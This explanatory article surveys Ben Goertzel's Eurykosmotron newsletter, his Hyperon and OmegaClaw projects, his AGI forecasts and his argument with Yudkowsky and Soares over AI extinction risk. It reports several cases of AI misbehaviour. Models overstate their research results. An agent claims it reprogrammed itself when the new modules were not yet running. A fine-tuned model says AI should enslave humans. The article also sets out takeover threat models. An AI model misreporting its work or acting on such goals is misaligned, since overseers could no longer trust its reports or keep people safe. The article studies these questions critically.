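# Ben Goertzel's Eurykosmotron Substack: origins, main themes and the case against AI doom

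## What Eurykosmotron is and where it came from

Eurykosmotron is a Substack newsletter by Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher and entrepreneur. It mainly discusses how near artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, who should build and control it, and whether it is likely to wipe people out. Goertzel thinks extinction is unlikely but possible. He also runs several of the projects he recommends to readers, which is why much of the newsletter is news from his own laboratory.

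IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* credits Goertzel with popularizing the term "artificial general intelligence" through a 2007 book of that name, and credits Shane Legg, later a cofounder of DeepMind, with suggesting it. Goertzel writes in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* (2026) that he has led the annual AGI research conference since 2006 and founded SingularityNET, a decentralized network for AI services, in 2017. Before SingularityNET he designed OpenCog, an open-source framework for building AGI. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020) also lists him as a former chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, which made the humanoid robot Sophia, and a former director of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organization of Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose predictions of doom he now disputes. According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 072*,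 he was born in Brazil to American parents, lived in Hong Kong for a long time and moved his base to a rural island near Seattle in 2020. The same biography lists parapsychology among his research fields, along with bioinformatics and computational finance.

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 072*, from late 2022, Goertzel describes AGI as an informal term for computer systems that can do what people would call intelligent, including things that nobody programmed or trained them to do. Narrow AI lacks that last ability. His example was AlphaFold, the program that predicts how proteins fold. At the time, somebody had to give it new data or change its algorithm before it could handle unusually floppy proteins, and it would have needed the same help with a molecule from an alien chemistry. A human expert would try without that help. He doesn't think human intelligence is the most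 general possible either, since people are very bad at mazes in 977 dimensions. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability at more or less everything. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that learn mainly by predicting text. Goertzel expects them to be a useful part of an AGI but doubts that they can become one on their own.

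### The posting record

The newsletter was running by October 19, 2022, the date of one of its early posts. The essay "Three Viable Paths to True AGI", which Rutt thought he had seen on the Substack, dates from the same few months. Goertzel told Rutt that the essay grew out of long walks on the beach with the AI researcher Joscha Bach after that year's AGI conference. The Lifeboat Foundation dates Goertzel's opening keynote at the conference to August 20.

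Goertzel had for years kept a blog called The Multiverse According to Ben, where he wrote about AGI, physics, psi (telepathy, precognition and the like) and politics. The newsletter covers the same mix of subjects and continues a dispute from the blog. In 2010 he published a post there called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", which attacked the case for AI doom that the institute, now called MIRI, was making at the time.

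The archive of Goertzel's *Eurykosmotron* shows only twelve posts from October 2022 to October 2025: two in the last months of 2022, five in 2023, four in 2024 and one in 2025. He introduced Hyperseed-1, a set of basic concepts for AGI reasoning, on November 27, 2024, then published nothing until October 1, 2025, when he answered Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in "Why 'Everyone Dies' Gets AGI All Wrong". That reply had 86 likes by November 2025, nearly twice as many as any of the other eleven posts.

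The two posts from late 2022 show the blog's range. "Someone Should Start a Serious Singularitarian Political Movement" appeared on October 19 with the subtitle "By Early 2025 at Latest". Singularitarians expect a Singularity, when self-improving machines begin to change the world faster than people can follow. "Reflections on the World-Crystal" followed on November 3, and its subtitle describes "out-there ideas", mostly other people's, with some variations of Goertzel's own.

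Eurykosmotron's posts are mostly about AI, though its tagline is much broader. The version reproduced in a list of recommendations on Leventov's Substack, *Engineering Ideas*, includes AGI, frontier science, "maniacal metaphysics, decentralizationist politics", life extension, and "psi and psychedelics". Eight of the twelve posts have AGI or a GPT model in the title or subtitle, and none has psi or psychedelics. Goertzel wrote in response to new models and arguments. He covered ChatGPT in January 2023, a proposal for provably safe AI in May 2024, and OpenAI's o1 model twice in two days that October. He also used the newsletter to announce a summit on beneficial AGI in Panama City.

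Goertzel posted more often in 2026, publishing at least six posts, more than in all of 2023. The ones about his own work are long and technical. *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* describes a conversation about the mathematics of honesty with Max Botnick, an experimental agent that his team built. *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe* came out in two parts about a week apart. *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, published after the AGI-26 conference in San Francisco, proposes a method by which groups of such agents could help build their own successors. The OpenBGI post is a recruitment notice seeking experienced executives, researchers and investors for an organization he was then setting up.

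LLMs now do some of the work as well. For the honesty discussion, what Goertzel calls a small committee of them drafted a thirty-page mathematical paper within an hour or two, with GPT-5.5-Pro doing most of the drafting. He still had to read it, push back and fix the sloppy parts, and he doesn't rate it among his better works. Even so, the agent found a weakness in the paper's assumptions that he had missed. So the formal argument in a paper linked from the 2026 posts is no longer a sign that a specialist spent weeks on it.

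### The wider world

The newsletter's name goes back to a blog that Goertzel started in March 2016. In its opening post, *Incipit Eurycosmos* (2016), he explains that "eury" is a Greek-based prefix for "wide". The "eurycosm" is the wider world, which includes the physical and mental worlds as people usually conceive them, plus whatever else there is. He rejected "metacosm" because it suggested something outside the world altogether, and "macrocosm" made him think of outer space. The newsletter's title spells the root with a k and adds "-tron", as in machines such as the cyclotron. "Wide-world machine" would be a fair translation, though that is inferred from the word's parts, not taken from Goertzel.

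*Euryphysics* (Goertzel, 2017), a paper for a journal issue on psi, also sketches a theory of the eurycosm in twenty-three numbered principles. In this theory, ordinary space and time are one part of a larger realm that is largely mind-like. Raw awareness can belong to anything in that realm, which makes the theory a form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of the world. Things far apart in physical space may be close together in the eurycosm, which is how Goertzel would explain telepathy between twins, if it occurs.

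He builds the rest from acts of observation. One thing represents another, for a given observer, if attending to the second makes the observer more likely to attend to the first. A pattern represents something as something simpler. He introduces time late in the construction. Some parts of an observation are more surprising than others, and a chain of such differences makes up a local time axis. He adds that any model of the eurycosm, including his own, will leave out something substantial.

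Goertzel warned the blog's readers that they would find "highly speculative and tentative brainstormy ideas" there, and in the paper he writes that he could as well have called his principles hypotheses or semi-educated guesses. Most scientists do not accept that psi phenomena exist. Goertzel also concedes that it is unclear how far repeatable experiments could reach the eurycosm, which leaves a doubter with little to test. His views on AI, including his claims about language models, do not depend on this metaphysics, so it gives readers no reason to accept or reject them.

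Goertzel's tolerance for inconsistency does carry over. In *Incipit Eurycosmos* he remarks that a complex observer, such as a person or a society, need not be logically consistent. Ten years later, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he says the same about human and artificial values. He points out that the logic engine in his own AGI system works without a consistent overall view of the world, and assembles a consistent picture of part of it when a task requires one. He needs this tolerance because he holds two views about what should become of humanity that are in tension.

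### Cosmism and the question of a successor

The first of those views is cosmism, a name that goes back to Russian thinkers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, among them the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who thought humanity's task was to spread through space and overcome death. Goertzel set out his version in 2010 in a blog called A Cosmist Manifesto, which he later revised into a book. He meant it as a plain introduction to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. In the book he describes minds that grow, merge with machines, copy themselves into computers and move out among the stars, and he says joy, growth and choice should guide them.

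In its strongest form, cosmism gives *Homo sapiens* no special claim to survive, and Goertzel accepts this. In the 2026 post, he writes that individuals, civilizations and species rise and fall, and that this is all right because the universe has been doing the same thing since the Big Bang. He adds that, as a 59-year-old with a wife he loves, five children, a granddaughter and a house in the forest, he is very attached to the human species and would really like it to continue alongside whatever comes next.

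An idea of Dan Faggella's prompted this confession. Faggella, a friend of Goertzel's who writes and speaks about the long-term future of AI, argues that the deepest moral aim of AGI is to build a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. In his view, if such a successor displaced human beings, the project would have succeeded. Goertzel says he has mixed feelings. He understands the view and has published related ideas, but he won't adopt it as a goal.

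He doesn't try to argue the conflict away either. He borrows from David Weinbaum (also known as Weaver), whose theory of open-ended intelligence describes living things as both preserving and outgrowing themselves. In that theory, anything that grows is normally pulled in both directions. Humanity went through something similar with agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, and each time it survived but became very different. This reasonably describes how a person can hold both views, but it doesn't help in choosing between them. A choice might be needed if somebody could build Faggella's successor and doing so would end the human race.

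For practical purposes, though, Goertzel counts as a catastrophe anything that does major harm to humans in the near to medium term, such as killing them, enslaving them or ruining their lives, however magnificent the successor that results. He wants to avoid catastrophe first, then reach material abundance for everybody, and only after that explore the broader cosmist futures. His optimism about AI therefore doesn't come from indifference to extinction.

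Goertzel makes an exception for gradual change that people choose. In "The Last of the Unmodified", a story he wrote with Claude, people choose over several generations to upload themselves into a digital world and become something other than human. The old form of humanity dwindles, but no one erases it. Goertzel calls this "succession by consent, not replacement by force", and even as a husband and grandfather he would not call it a catastrophe. He objects to forcing an irreversible change on humanity too quickly for it to have a say.

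There is a decent cosmist case for drawing the line there. If choice is part of what makes a future good, a successor that takes over by force destroys part of what was supposed to make it worthy. Faggella could reply that a sufficiently valuable mind would outweigh the loss. Goertzel gives no argument against this, only his attachment to his family and his species, though most people would probably find that reason enough.

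The timescale is harder to reconcile with his other beliefs. The kind of consent he describes takes generations, yet he wrote in the OpenBGI post that human-level AGI could arrive within 12 to 18 months, or more slowly in 36 to 48. In *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira*, a 2026 debate, the podcaster Liron Shapira headed the discussion of what follows "AGI to Superintelligence — FOOM in a Matter of Months" ("foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff). On that schedule, superintelligence would arrive long before humanity had decided whether to consent. People could still take generations to decide, but only if the superintelligence let them, and Goertzel and his opponents disagree mainly about whether to expect one that would.

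## How the newsletter judges progress toward AGI

Goertzel has held since the newsletter began that LLMs can be part of an AGI but not its core, though he has softened the claim. In *Is ChatGPT Real Progress Toward Human-Level AGI?*, Goertzel (2023) called the architecture behind ChatGPT "totally incapable" of human-level general intelligence "by its basic nature". In the OpenBGI post of May 2026, he allows that predicting the next word could in theory lead to superhuman intelligence given unlimited resources, but objects that nobody has them in practice. The later version is easier to defend, but better training methods could overturn it by reducing the resources needed.

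### The 2022 essay and its three routes

"Three Viable Paths to True AGI" came out a few months before ChatGPT. When Goertzel discussed it on The Jim Rutt Show, he and Rutt talked about GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2. He complained that deep neural nets store a huge number of particular patterns, cleverly weighted by context, but never form abstractions from them that would carry over to unfamiliar situations. His example, which he thought came from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, was a model that had to get a big table through a small door and proposed using a table saw. A table saw is a saw mounted in a flat surface, not a tool for cutting tables in half. Goertzel pointed out that the model didn't use this information even though its training data included carpentry manuals that explain it.

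He also told Rutt that perhaps no single human task requires general intelligence, because a narrow system with enough data and computing power might master any one of them. General intelligence would still be needed to do things that nobody has done before, he said, citing Einstein, Jimi Hendrix and Matisse. He didn't think a system could reach that level of innovation by studying surface patterns in earlier work.

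The essay's three routes to AGI draw on nature at different levels. The cognition-level route lists what minds do, such as perceiving, planning and remembering facts, and looks for a good algorithm for each without copying the biology. Goertzel compared this to the early aircraft designers, who took wings from birds but gave up on flapping. The brain-level route is to build a large simulation of the brain, with far more realistic neurons than those in deep learning. The main obstacle is a lack of data, since no instrument can record activity across large areas of the cortex in enough detail to show how abstractions form.

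In the chemistry-level route, small programs act on one another and produce new ones, like molecules reacting in a soup, in the hope that something intelligent evolves. Goertzel imagined 10,000 vats of such programs, with a machine-learning system that picks the hundred most promising vats and refills the worst with variations on what the promising ones contain. He bet on the cognition-level route, partly because it could incorporate the other two, with brain-like networks handling vision and an artificial chemistry supplying odd new ideas.

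### ChatGPT and o1

In the January 2023 post, Goertzel's main diagnosis is that LLMs lack "symbol grounding", meaning that they have no coherent model of the world their words refer to. He sees their plausible nonsense, such as ChatGPT telling someone that he cofounded OpenAI, as a symptom of this. A fact-checker would make ChatGPT far more useful, he writes, but it would still only rearrange pieces of human knowledge.

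Goertzel's best evidence was letter puzzles that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had given to GPT-3. If abc becomes abd, what does xyz become? One could answer xya, wrapping round to the start of the alphabet, or xyd, copying the d literally. GPT-3 answered xye. Goertzel concluded that it was interpolating between similar examples because it couldn't think, and he felt confident, without trying it, that ChatGPT had the same weakness. A reader, Aurelia Song, objected in the comments that the puzzle is unfair because LLMs don't take in words letter by letter. She posted a conversation in which ChatGPT, given separate letters, first answered Z and then, after some coaching, A. The wrong answers were therefore partly due to how the model received text, which made them weak evidence about the architecture's limits.

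Goertzel compared LLMs with human minds at greater length in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). There he quotes the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun calling LLMs an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, though Goertzel wouldn't go that far himself. He had a similarly mixed reaction to OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. He titled his October 2, 2024 post about it "A Big Step, But Not Exactly Towards AGI", and the next day he used a simple Python coding example in a post titled "GPT o1 Does Not Know What It's Doing". Hyperseed-1, from November 2024, is part of his alternative approach, and its concepts might help an AGI's reasoning engine decide which inferences to try.

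### Four cracks in scaling

By May 2026, Goertzel thought the industry's faith in ever-larger LLMs was visibly breaking, and he listed four "cracks". First, he writes that tenfold increases in training compute now yield only about a twofold improvement on benchmarks, and that memory across sessions comes mostly from software around the model. Second, senior people have left, including OpenAI's chief research officer and the head of Meta's FAIR laboratory. Third, he says regulators and government buyers increasingly want systems they can audit. Fourth, he says the labs have made computing commitments on the scale of a hundred billion dollars that their revenue may not support.

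Only the empirical crack is direct evidence about what larger LLMs can do. Researchers leave jobs for many reasons, and a company can go bankrupt even if its technology works. Goertzel gives no source for the figure that ten times the compute doubles capability. He also doesn't explain what it means to double a benchmark result, which is impossible for a model that already scores 60 percent. Nor does the figure show a flattening curve. If every tenfold increase in compute doubles capability, then capability grows as compute to the power of about 0.3, and the proportional return is the same at every scale. To show that returns have fallen, he would need an earlier, higher ratio for comparison.

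"Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, partly supports Goertzel's view that scale isn't enough. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10^26 operations. Outside estimates of their compute have typically been too high, so anyone who relied on them would have underrated what Anthropic got from its compute. But the improvements Kaplan describes went into LLMs, the architecture that Goertzel expected to reach its limits. Kaplan also still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

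### Shallow recombination and the proofs of 2026

In his 2026 debate with Shapira, transcribed in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel said that LLMs are still bad at grounding their reasoning in observed reality and at several kinds of memory, including memory for past episodes. Unlike a brain, which keeps changing as it thinks, they don't learn continually. A lab trains a model, freezes its internal weights and releases it, because further training tends to overwrite what the model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. He also said that LLMs are derivative and only recombine their training material "in a shallow way".

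The charge of shallowness has not held up well. In mid-May, at about the time of the OpenBGI post, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. Schneier (2026) still wrote in August, in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians, and by then Anthropic had published only an attempt by Claude at the Riemann hypothesis. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, October 2026, "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding"). They also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which approximations a computer can find efficiently. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on that conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces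 a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson (October 2026) in "The Mathocalypse". A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

These results meet the test Goertzel described to Rutt in 2022, at least in mathematics. Nobody had achieved them before, so there was no pattern of past solutions to copy.

His reply, which he gave to Shapira, is that LLMs do well in mathematics and programming because engineers put them in a loop with other software, such as a proof checker, which supplies the grounding that the LLM lacks. On this account, a theorem-proving system is already a hybrid of the kind he recommends. This explains grounding better than creativity, since a checker can reject a bad proof but doesn't produce a good one. OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on October 18, and the version for the Lean proof checker came a day later.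 The reply also risks making his claim untestable. Goertzel described the leaked code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as 600,000 lines of "neural-symbolic hackery". If every success of an LLM with tools counts as a success for hybrids, no result could show that an LLM was the core.

Research without a proof checker gives Goertzel better evidence. In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, which is close to what Goertzel means by poor grounding. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task. This is one task, and the models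 have improved quickly, but a machine that could take over AI research ought to do well on it. The proofs provide little evidence about continual learning or lasting memory, where his criticism is strongest.

### How Hyperon is supposed to work

Hyperon is the current form of the cognition-level route. It is built around the Atomspace, a large store of knowledge structured as a graph, or a network of items and the links between them. Links have types and weights, and the graph can hold facts, plans, sensory data and pieces of program. Algorithms for perception, memory, reasoning and learning all work on this one graph. Goertzel expects this to produce what he calls cognitive synergy, in which processes share some of their intermediate results and so can help each other when one gets stuck.

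The programs in the graph are written in MeTTa, a language his team designed so that a program could inspect and rewrite itself. Goertzel joked to Rutt that a university should teach it to first-year students to get rid of 99 percent of them.

Hyperon uses Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) for much of its reasoning. If the graph records that an animal is probably a bird and that most birds fly, PLN can conclude, with a stated degree of certainty, that the animal probably flies. A large graph permits too many inferences, so another component spreads importance values through it, and PLN works mainly on the items with high values. Goertzel sees this process as a form of evolution, with importance as fitness, two important pieces of knowledge combining like parents to produce a third, and the uncertainty in the reasoning as mutation. Hyperon also uses explicit evolutionary algorithms, which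 create small programs and new concepts by varying and combining the better ones.

Goertzel still wants to use neural networks, but to train many of them differently. The standard method, backpropagation, measures the error in a network's final output and sends corrections back through all its layers. In predictive coding, each part of the network predicts the activity of its neighbours and adjusts based on its own local errors. In 2022, citing work by the computer scientist Alex Ororbia, he hoped this would yield more compact networks that generalize better and connect more cleanly to a logical graph, but he called that a hypothesis. In the OpenBGI post he states without qualification that FabricPC, his side's predictive coding software, is stronger than backpropagation for continual learning and transfer, but he gives no measurements.

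Rutt asked whether all this was just "good old-fashioned AI", the rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s that failed because nobody could write enough rules. Goertzel answered that the old approach represented knowledge in logic, ignored uncertainty and relied on people to type the knowledge in. He keeps the logic and rejects the rest, which answers the historical complaint. A reader of the OpenBGI post raised a different objection: people have no reasoning engine in their heads either, and do hard thinking by writing things down, following their recipes and checking the results, which is roughly what Claude Code does. If that is enough for people, an LLM with a notebook and a computer may not need PLN.

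### OmegaClaw in practice

Hyperon's most visible product so far is OmegaClaw, an agent that Patrick Hammer of SingularityNET first wrote in a couple of hundred lines of MeTTa. It is modelled on OpenClaw, a program that lets an LLM act on its own through a computer and the internet. OmegaClaw adds a long-term symbolic memory in the Atomspace. It keeps running between conversations, and a user can suggest that it rewrite its own code while they are talking.

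The results are uneven. Goertzel told Shapira that an agent sometimes breaks itself with its own edits, or misreads what a user wants and does "the wrong dumb thing". His team used to let agents try changes on the running system, but now an agent clones itself and tests the change on the clone first.

Goertzel's main example is his conversation about honesty with Max Botnick, the agent that found a weakness in his mathematical paper. Max argued that a system can't correct false beliefs it can't detect. Goertzel revised the paper to include a bound on the agent's total dishonesty, with the denominator λθ − B. Here λ is the penalty for dishonesty, θ is the share of hidden inconsistencies that audits expose, and B reflects the burden of honest repairs. If θ is zero, no penalty is large enough to help. Max then estimated θ from its own history, which especially impressed Goertzel because the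 agent was connecting abstract mathematics to its own behaviour.

Max's figures are inconsistent. Max first said that five of its seven beliefs about itself had been inflated, and that it discovered this only when a colleague named Kevin challenged it. Later it said that Kevin had caught two of seven, and divided two by seven to get 0.286. If five beliefs were inflated and Kevin caught two of them, the share would be 0.4. Goertzel doesn't mention the discrepancy. In his subtitle, Goertzel says that the agent "Reprogrammed Itself Accordingly", but when he asked days later, Max replied that it had built the new audit modules and that they weren't yet running in its continuous loop. Goertzel himself says that Max is "definitely not human-level AGI yet". The exchange is interesting, but it is weak evidence that symbolic memory has cured an LLM of poor grounding.

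OmegaClaw doesn't yet test Goertzel's central claim either. It is the best-known system built to show that LLMs don't belong near the centre, but it still has one there. Fetch.ai, a partner in the ASI Alliance, explains in *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw* that the agent passes reasoning to two logic engines, PLN and Non-Axiomatic Logic, and that the LLM orchestrates them. Goertzel says in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* that his team is moving control step by step from the LLM into the Atomspace.

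The same post sets out how he would measure the effect. Groups of agents would add one mechanism at a time, compare the new version with the old under matched conditions, then keep, shelve or drop the mechanism. The tests would range from mazes and robot control to mathematical proof. To separate a mechanism's own contribution from its interactions with others, the team would run every combination. Three mechanisms would require eight versions, from one with none of them to one with all three. Goertzel argues that a worthwhile part should improve at least some measures when it is added, even if the big jump comes later. He is answering the possible objection that general intelligence might appear only when all the parts are together, so that a system with nineteen of its twenty parts would show nothing.

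This is a sensible plan, but he admits that the team doesn't yet have the tests. He reports no benchmark results for Hyperon or OmegaClaw in these posts. In an announcement by the ASI Alliance, he points to "extremely fast and scalable" versions of the Atomspace and MeTTa, which are achievements in infrastructure. *Seeding RSI* lists "one impressive demonstration" among the things that shouldn't count as real progress, and the conversation with Max fits that description.

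### Forecasts

Around 2007, Goertzel gave several talks titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". When Shapira suggested that this had been a decade too early, Goertzel answered that the species didn't really try until ChatGPT got the attention of people with money. The condition in the title makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. It is easier to check what he told Rutt in 2022, when he doubted that big technology companies would put huge funding into AGI because they would prefer AI that was easier to control. By 2026 he was describing trillion-dollar companies that focused on AGI.

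His central estimate for AGI is 2029, which he takes from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In a 2005 book, Kurzweil extrapolated the growth of computing power and predicted that affordable machines would match the human brain by then, with software catching up. Goertzel told Shapira that AGI might arrive in 2027 or slip to 2032. Kurzweil put the Singularity in 2045, but Goertzel expects an AGI to become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months, mostly by rewriting its own software.

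Goertzel criticizes scaling but still relies on a curve of computing power, because he considers hardware necessary but not sufficient for AGI. He accepts a weak form of the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that methods which exploit more computing tend to beat hand-crafted ones, but he rejects the idea that scale is all one needs.

The OpenBGI post's estimate of 12 to 18 months, counted from May 2026, points to between May and November 2027. Goertzel says it could "easily" take 36 to 48 months instead, which would mean 2029 or 2030 and agrees with Kurzweil. The shorter range appears in a recruitment notice, where urgency helps attract people, and he offers no calculation for it. Reaching human level in 2027 also wouldn't necessarily vindicate Hyperon. If an LLM-based system did it, Goertzel would have been wrong about the architecture despite being right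 about the timing.

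## The argument against AI doom

Goertzel forecasts that superintelligence may be only a few years away. In October 2025, he explained why he doesn't expect it to kill everyone. His piece, *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, is a reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves as intended, but nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the system is trying to do. They think its wants will probably match its trainers' intentions only loosely. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception. Even without hating anyone, a superintelligence with such wants could use up the resources people live on, or remove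 people because they might interfere, and people would lose the fight.

The book limits this claim to a superintelligence built with anything remotely like current techniques and the present understanding of AI. Goertzel says the book treats beneficial AGI as impossible, but a reader pointed out under the essay that it doesn't. The reader thinks neural networks can't be made safe enough because they are "grown" and not "crafted". Goertzel could have replied that Hyperon is mostly crafted, and he does say his team designs it for self-understanding and moral agency. But he would still have to show that his team understands it well enough, and the LLM inside OmegaClaw is a current technique.

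### A quarter-century of disagreement

Yudkowsky visited Webmind, Goertzel's AI company in New York, in 2000. He urged the staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about how to make it good for everyone. He also showed Goertzel Flare, a programming language he was developing to build AGI. Goertzel calls this a contradiction, but he told Shapira that Yudkowsky believed at the time that he alone knew how to build AGI safely. Yudkowsky later contributed a paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), to a book Goertzel was editing.

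In his essay, Goertzel dates his time as head of research at Yudkowsky's institute to the early 2000s. In his 2010 post on the "Scary Idea", which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies republished, he links the job title to 2008, when Yudkowsky's institute and Goertzel's company funded the start of OpenCog. He wrote that OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The post is much closer to the events, so its account is probably more accurate.

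The Scary Idea was that anyone who built advanced AGI without first proving it safe would very probably end the human race. Goertzel said he had never seen a clear argument for this, so he assembled one from four premises:

- A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into something with little respect for them.
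- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff", or very rapid self-improvement, is fairly likely.
- A hard takeoff from a system without proven safety would probably produce one that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

He found the first premise reasonably plausible and agreed much less with the others. He wrote that human values had changed many times and seemed fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but wouldn't put odds on it. His 2026 forecast of a fast takeoff brings him much closer to the third premise.

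### From "might" to "almost certainly"

The 2025 essay repeats Goertzel's main complaint from 2010. He agrees that nobody can rule out extinction, but says his opponents slide from "might kill everyone" to "almost certainly will". He again objects to treating AI as a mind drawn at random from the space of all possible minds, which he writes nobody is going to do. He says people will make "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans.

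Goertzel is right that picking a mind at random reveals little about what engineers will build, but the 2025 book's argument doesn't depend on a random pick. The book's concern is that many different sets of wants would produce the same good behaviour in training, and that only a few of them would keep people safe once the system became far more powerful. Goertzel needs a reason to think his methods will produce one of those few, and calling the result a "mind child" assumes that they will. The book's near-certainty also goes beyond its evidence, because an analogy with evolution can show that training may go wrong, but not that it almost certainly will.

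Yudkowsky and Soares don't seem to have answered the essay. The closest thing to an official reply is an earlier exchange, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, began by saying that he and Goertzel agreed that AGI was likely this century, that it was a potential existential risk, and that a good result would take careful effort. They disagreed about how high the risk was and what to do about it.

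Not knowing the odds isn't a reason to go ahead, either. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio writes that with stakes this high, people should want very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. Goertzel doesn't conclude that, but he wants to build AGI soon, which also needs strong evidence.

### Minds that grow

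Goertzel thinks his opponents' deepest mistake is to treat intelligence as pure optimization. The standard formal definition, by Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, roughly treats it that way. It scores an agent by summing 2^(−K(e)) × V(e) over every computable environment e, where V(e) is the reward the agent can expect to earn in e and K(e) is the length of the shortest program that describes e. Simple environments therefore count for more. The reward can be for anything, from curing malaria to making paper clips.

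In *Open-Ended Motivations*, Goertzel prefers Weinbaum's theory of open-ended intelligence, which he thinks gets much closer to what general intelligence is. In Weinbaum's terms, a mind has a drive to preserve itself (individuation) and a drive to outgrow itself (self-transcendence). Goertzel had already used the theory to answer Bostrom and Yudkowsky in an academic paper, *Superintelligence* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book of the same main title. He argues that a mind that keeps outgrowing itself is unlikely to stay fixed on one stupid goal while coming to understand everything else.

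*The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) summarizes a theory of evil that Goertzel built on the same two drives, individuation and self-transformation, in a post called "Facing the Meta-Abstracted Dragon". In this theory, a healthy mind keeps both drives within a workable range. Too much individuation makes its boundaries rigid and confining, and too little makes it dissolve. Too little self-transformation leads to stagnation, and too much leads to grandiosity. A struggle with others over limited resources is usually what pushes a system out of range. Evil is therefore something that happens to people, companies and nations, and Goertzel says it has happened to him more than once.

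This is a humane way to think about bad behaviour but a poor argument for optimism. Neither drive includes any concern for others. An empire can defend its borders and reinvent itself for centuries while treating its neighbours terribly. An AGI that rewrites itself during an arms race would face the same pressures that Goertzel says produce grandiosity.

Shapira argued that AI systems will keep getting better at achieving the outcomes they aim for, and that everyone lives on the same game board, so one player's success can be another's defeat. Goertzel called this "a very childish and irrelevant way to look at the universe". He agreed that a superintelligence would achieve many complex goals along the way, but said this wouldn't be the point of its existence. He compared it to his own ability to beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at every playground game, which he said hardly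 sums up his life.

But his daughter is safe because he loves her, and his indifference to winning at tag has little to do with it. Goertzel also said that how people conceive of superintelligences has no bearing on what those systems will do. If so, that counts against his picture of a growing, compassionate mind as much as against Shapira's game board.

### Does intelligence make minds kinder?

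The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Goertzel told Shapira that it is "very dishonest and misleading", and then agreed that it is probably true. He objects to how people use it. Shapira separated three claims: that some possible superintelligences have horrible values, that a large share of them do, and that people will build one that does. Goertzel accepts the first, isn't sure of the second and thinks only the third matters. Bostrom and Yudkowsky could agree with most of that. They use the thesis to rebut the claim that any sufficiently intelligent machine is bound to be good, not to show that a bad one is likely.

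Much therefore depends on whether intelligence and kindness tend to go together in practice. Goertzel cites evidence from animals: mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms and tend to show more warmth, and humans extend their compassion further than other mammals do. But mammals also nurse their young, and many live in groups, so evolution would have favored caring about each other regardless of intelligence. Octopuses are clever but mostly solitary and sometimes eat one another, and humans run factory farms despite their broader compassion.

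Goertzel himself gives the rival explanation in the 2026 post. Following the biologist E. O. Wilson, he traces selfishness to competition between individuals and self-sacrifice to competition between tribes, and says that tribal selection alone would produce ants. Ants die for their colonies but are not very intelligent. An AGI would not have undergone either kind of selection unless someone arranged it.

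Organizations are also a problem for the idea that greater capability reliably brings greater compassion. A company or an army can do things that none of its members could manage alone, yet it often behaves worse than they would. A soldier who would never hurt a neighbour may bomb a village on orders.

In the essay, Goertzel notes that training can meaningfully influence LLMs' behaviour, and takes this as a hint that machines can learn values. That is a fair point, but it doesn't link intelligence to good values, because trainers can instil bad ones too. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that it then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. The result partly supports Goertzel, because one narrow change in training changed the model's behaviour well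 beyond coding, as he would expect if values are integrated throughout a mind. But it also shows that a model can become malicious without becoming stupid.

It isn't clear that even people would converge on good values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that neither existing moral agreement nor past moral progress is good reason to expect people to converge on doing what is best after AGI.

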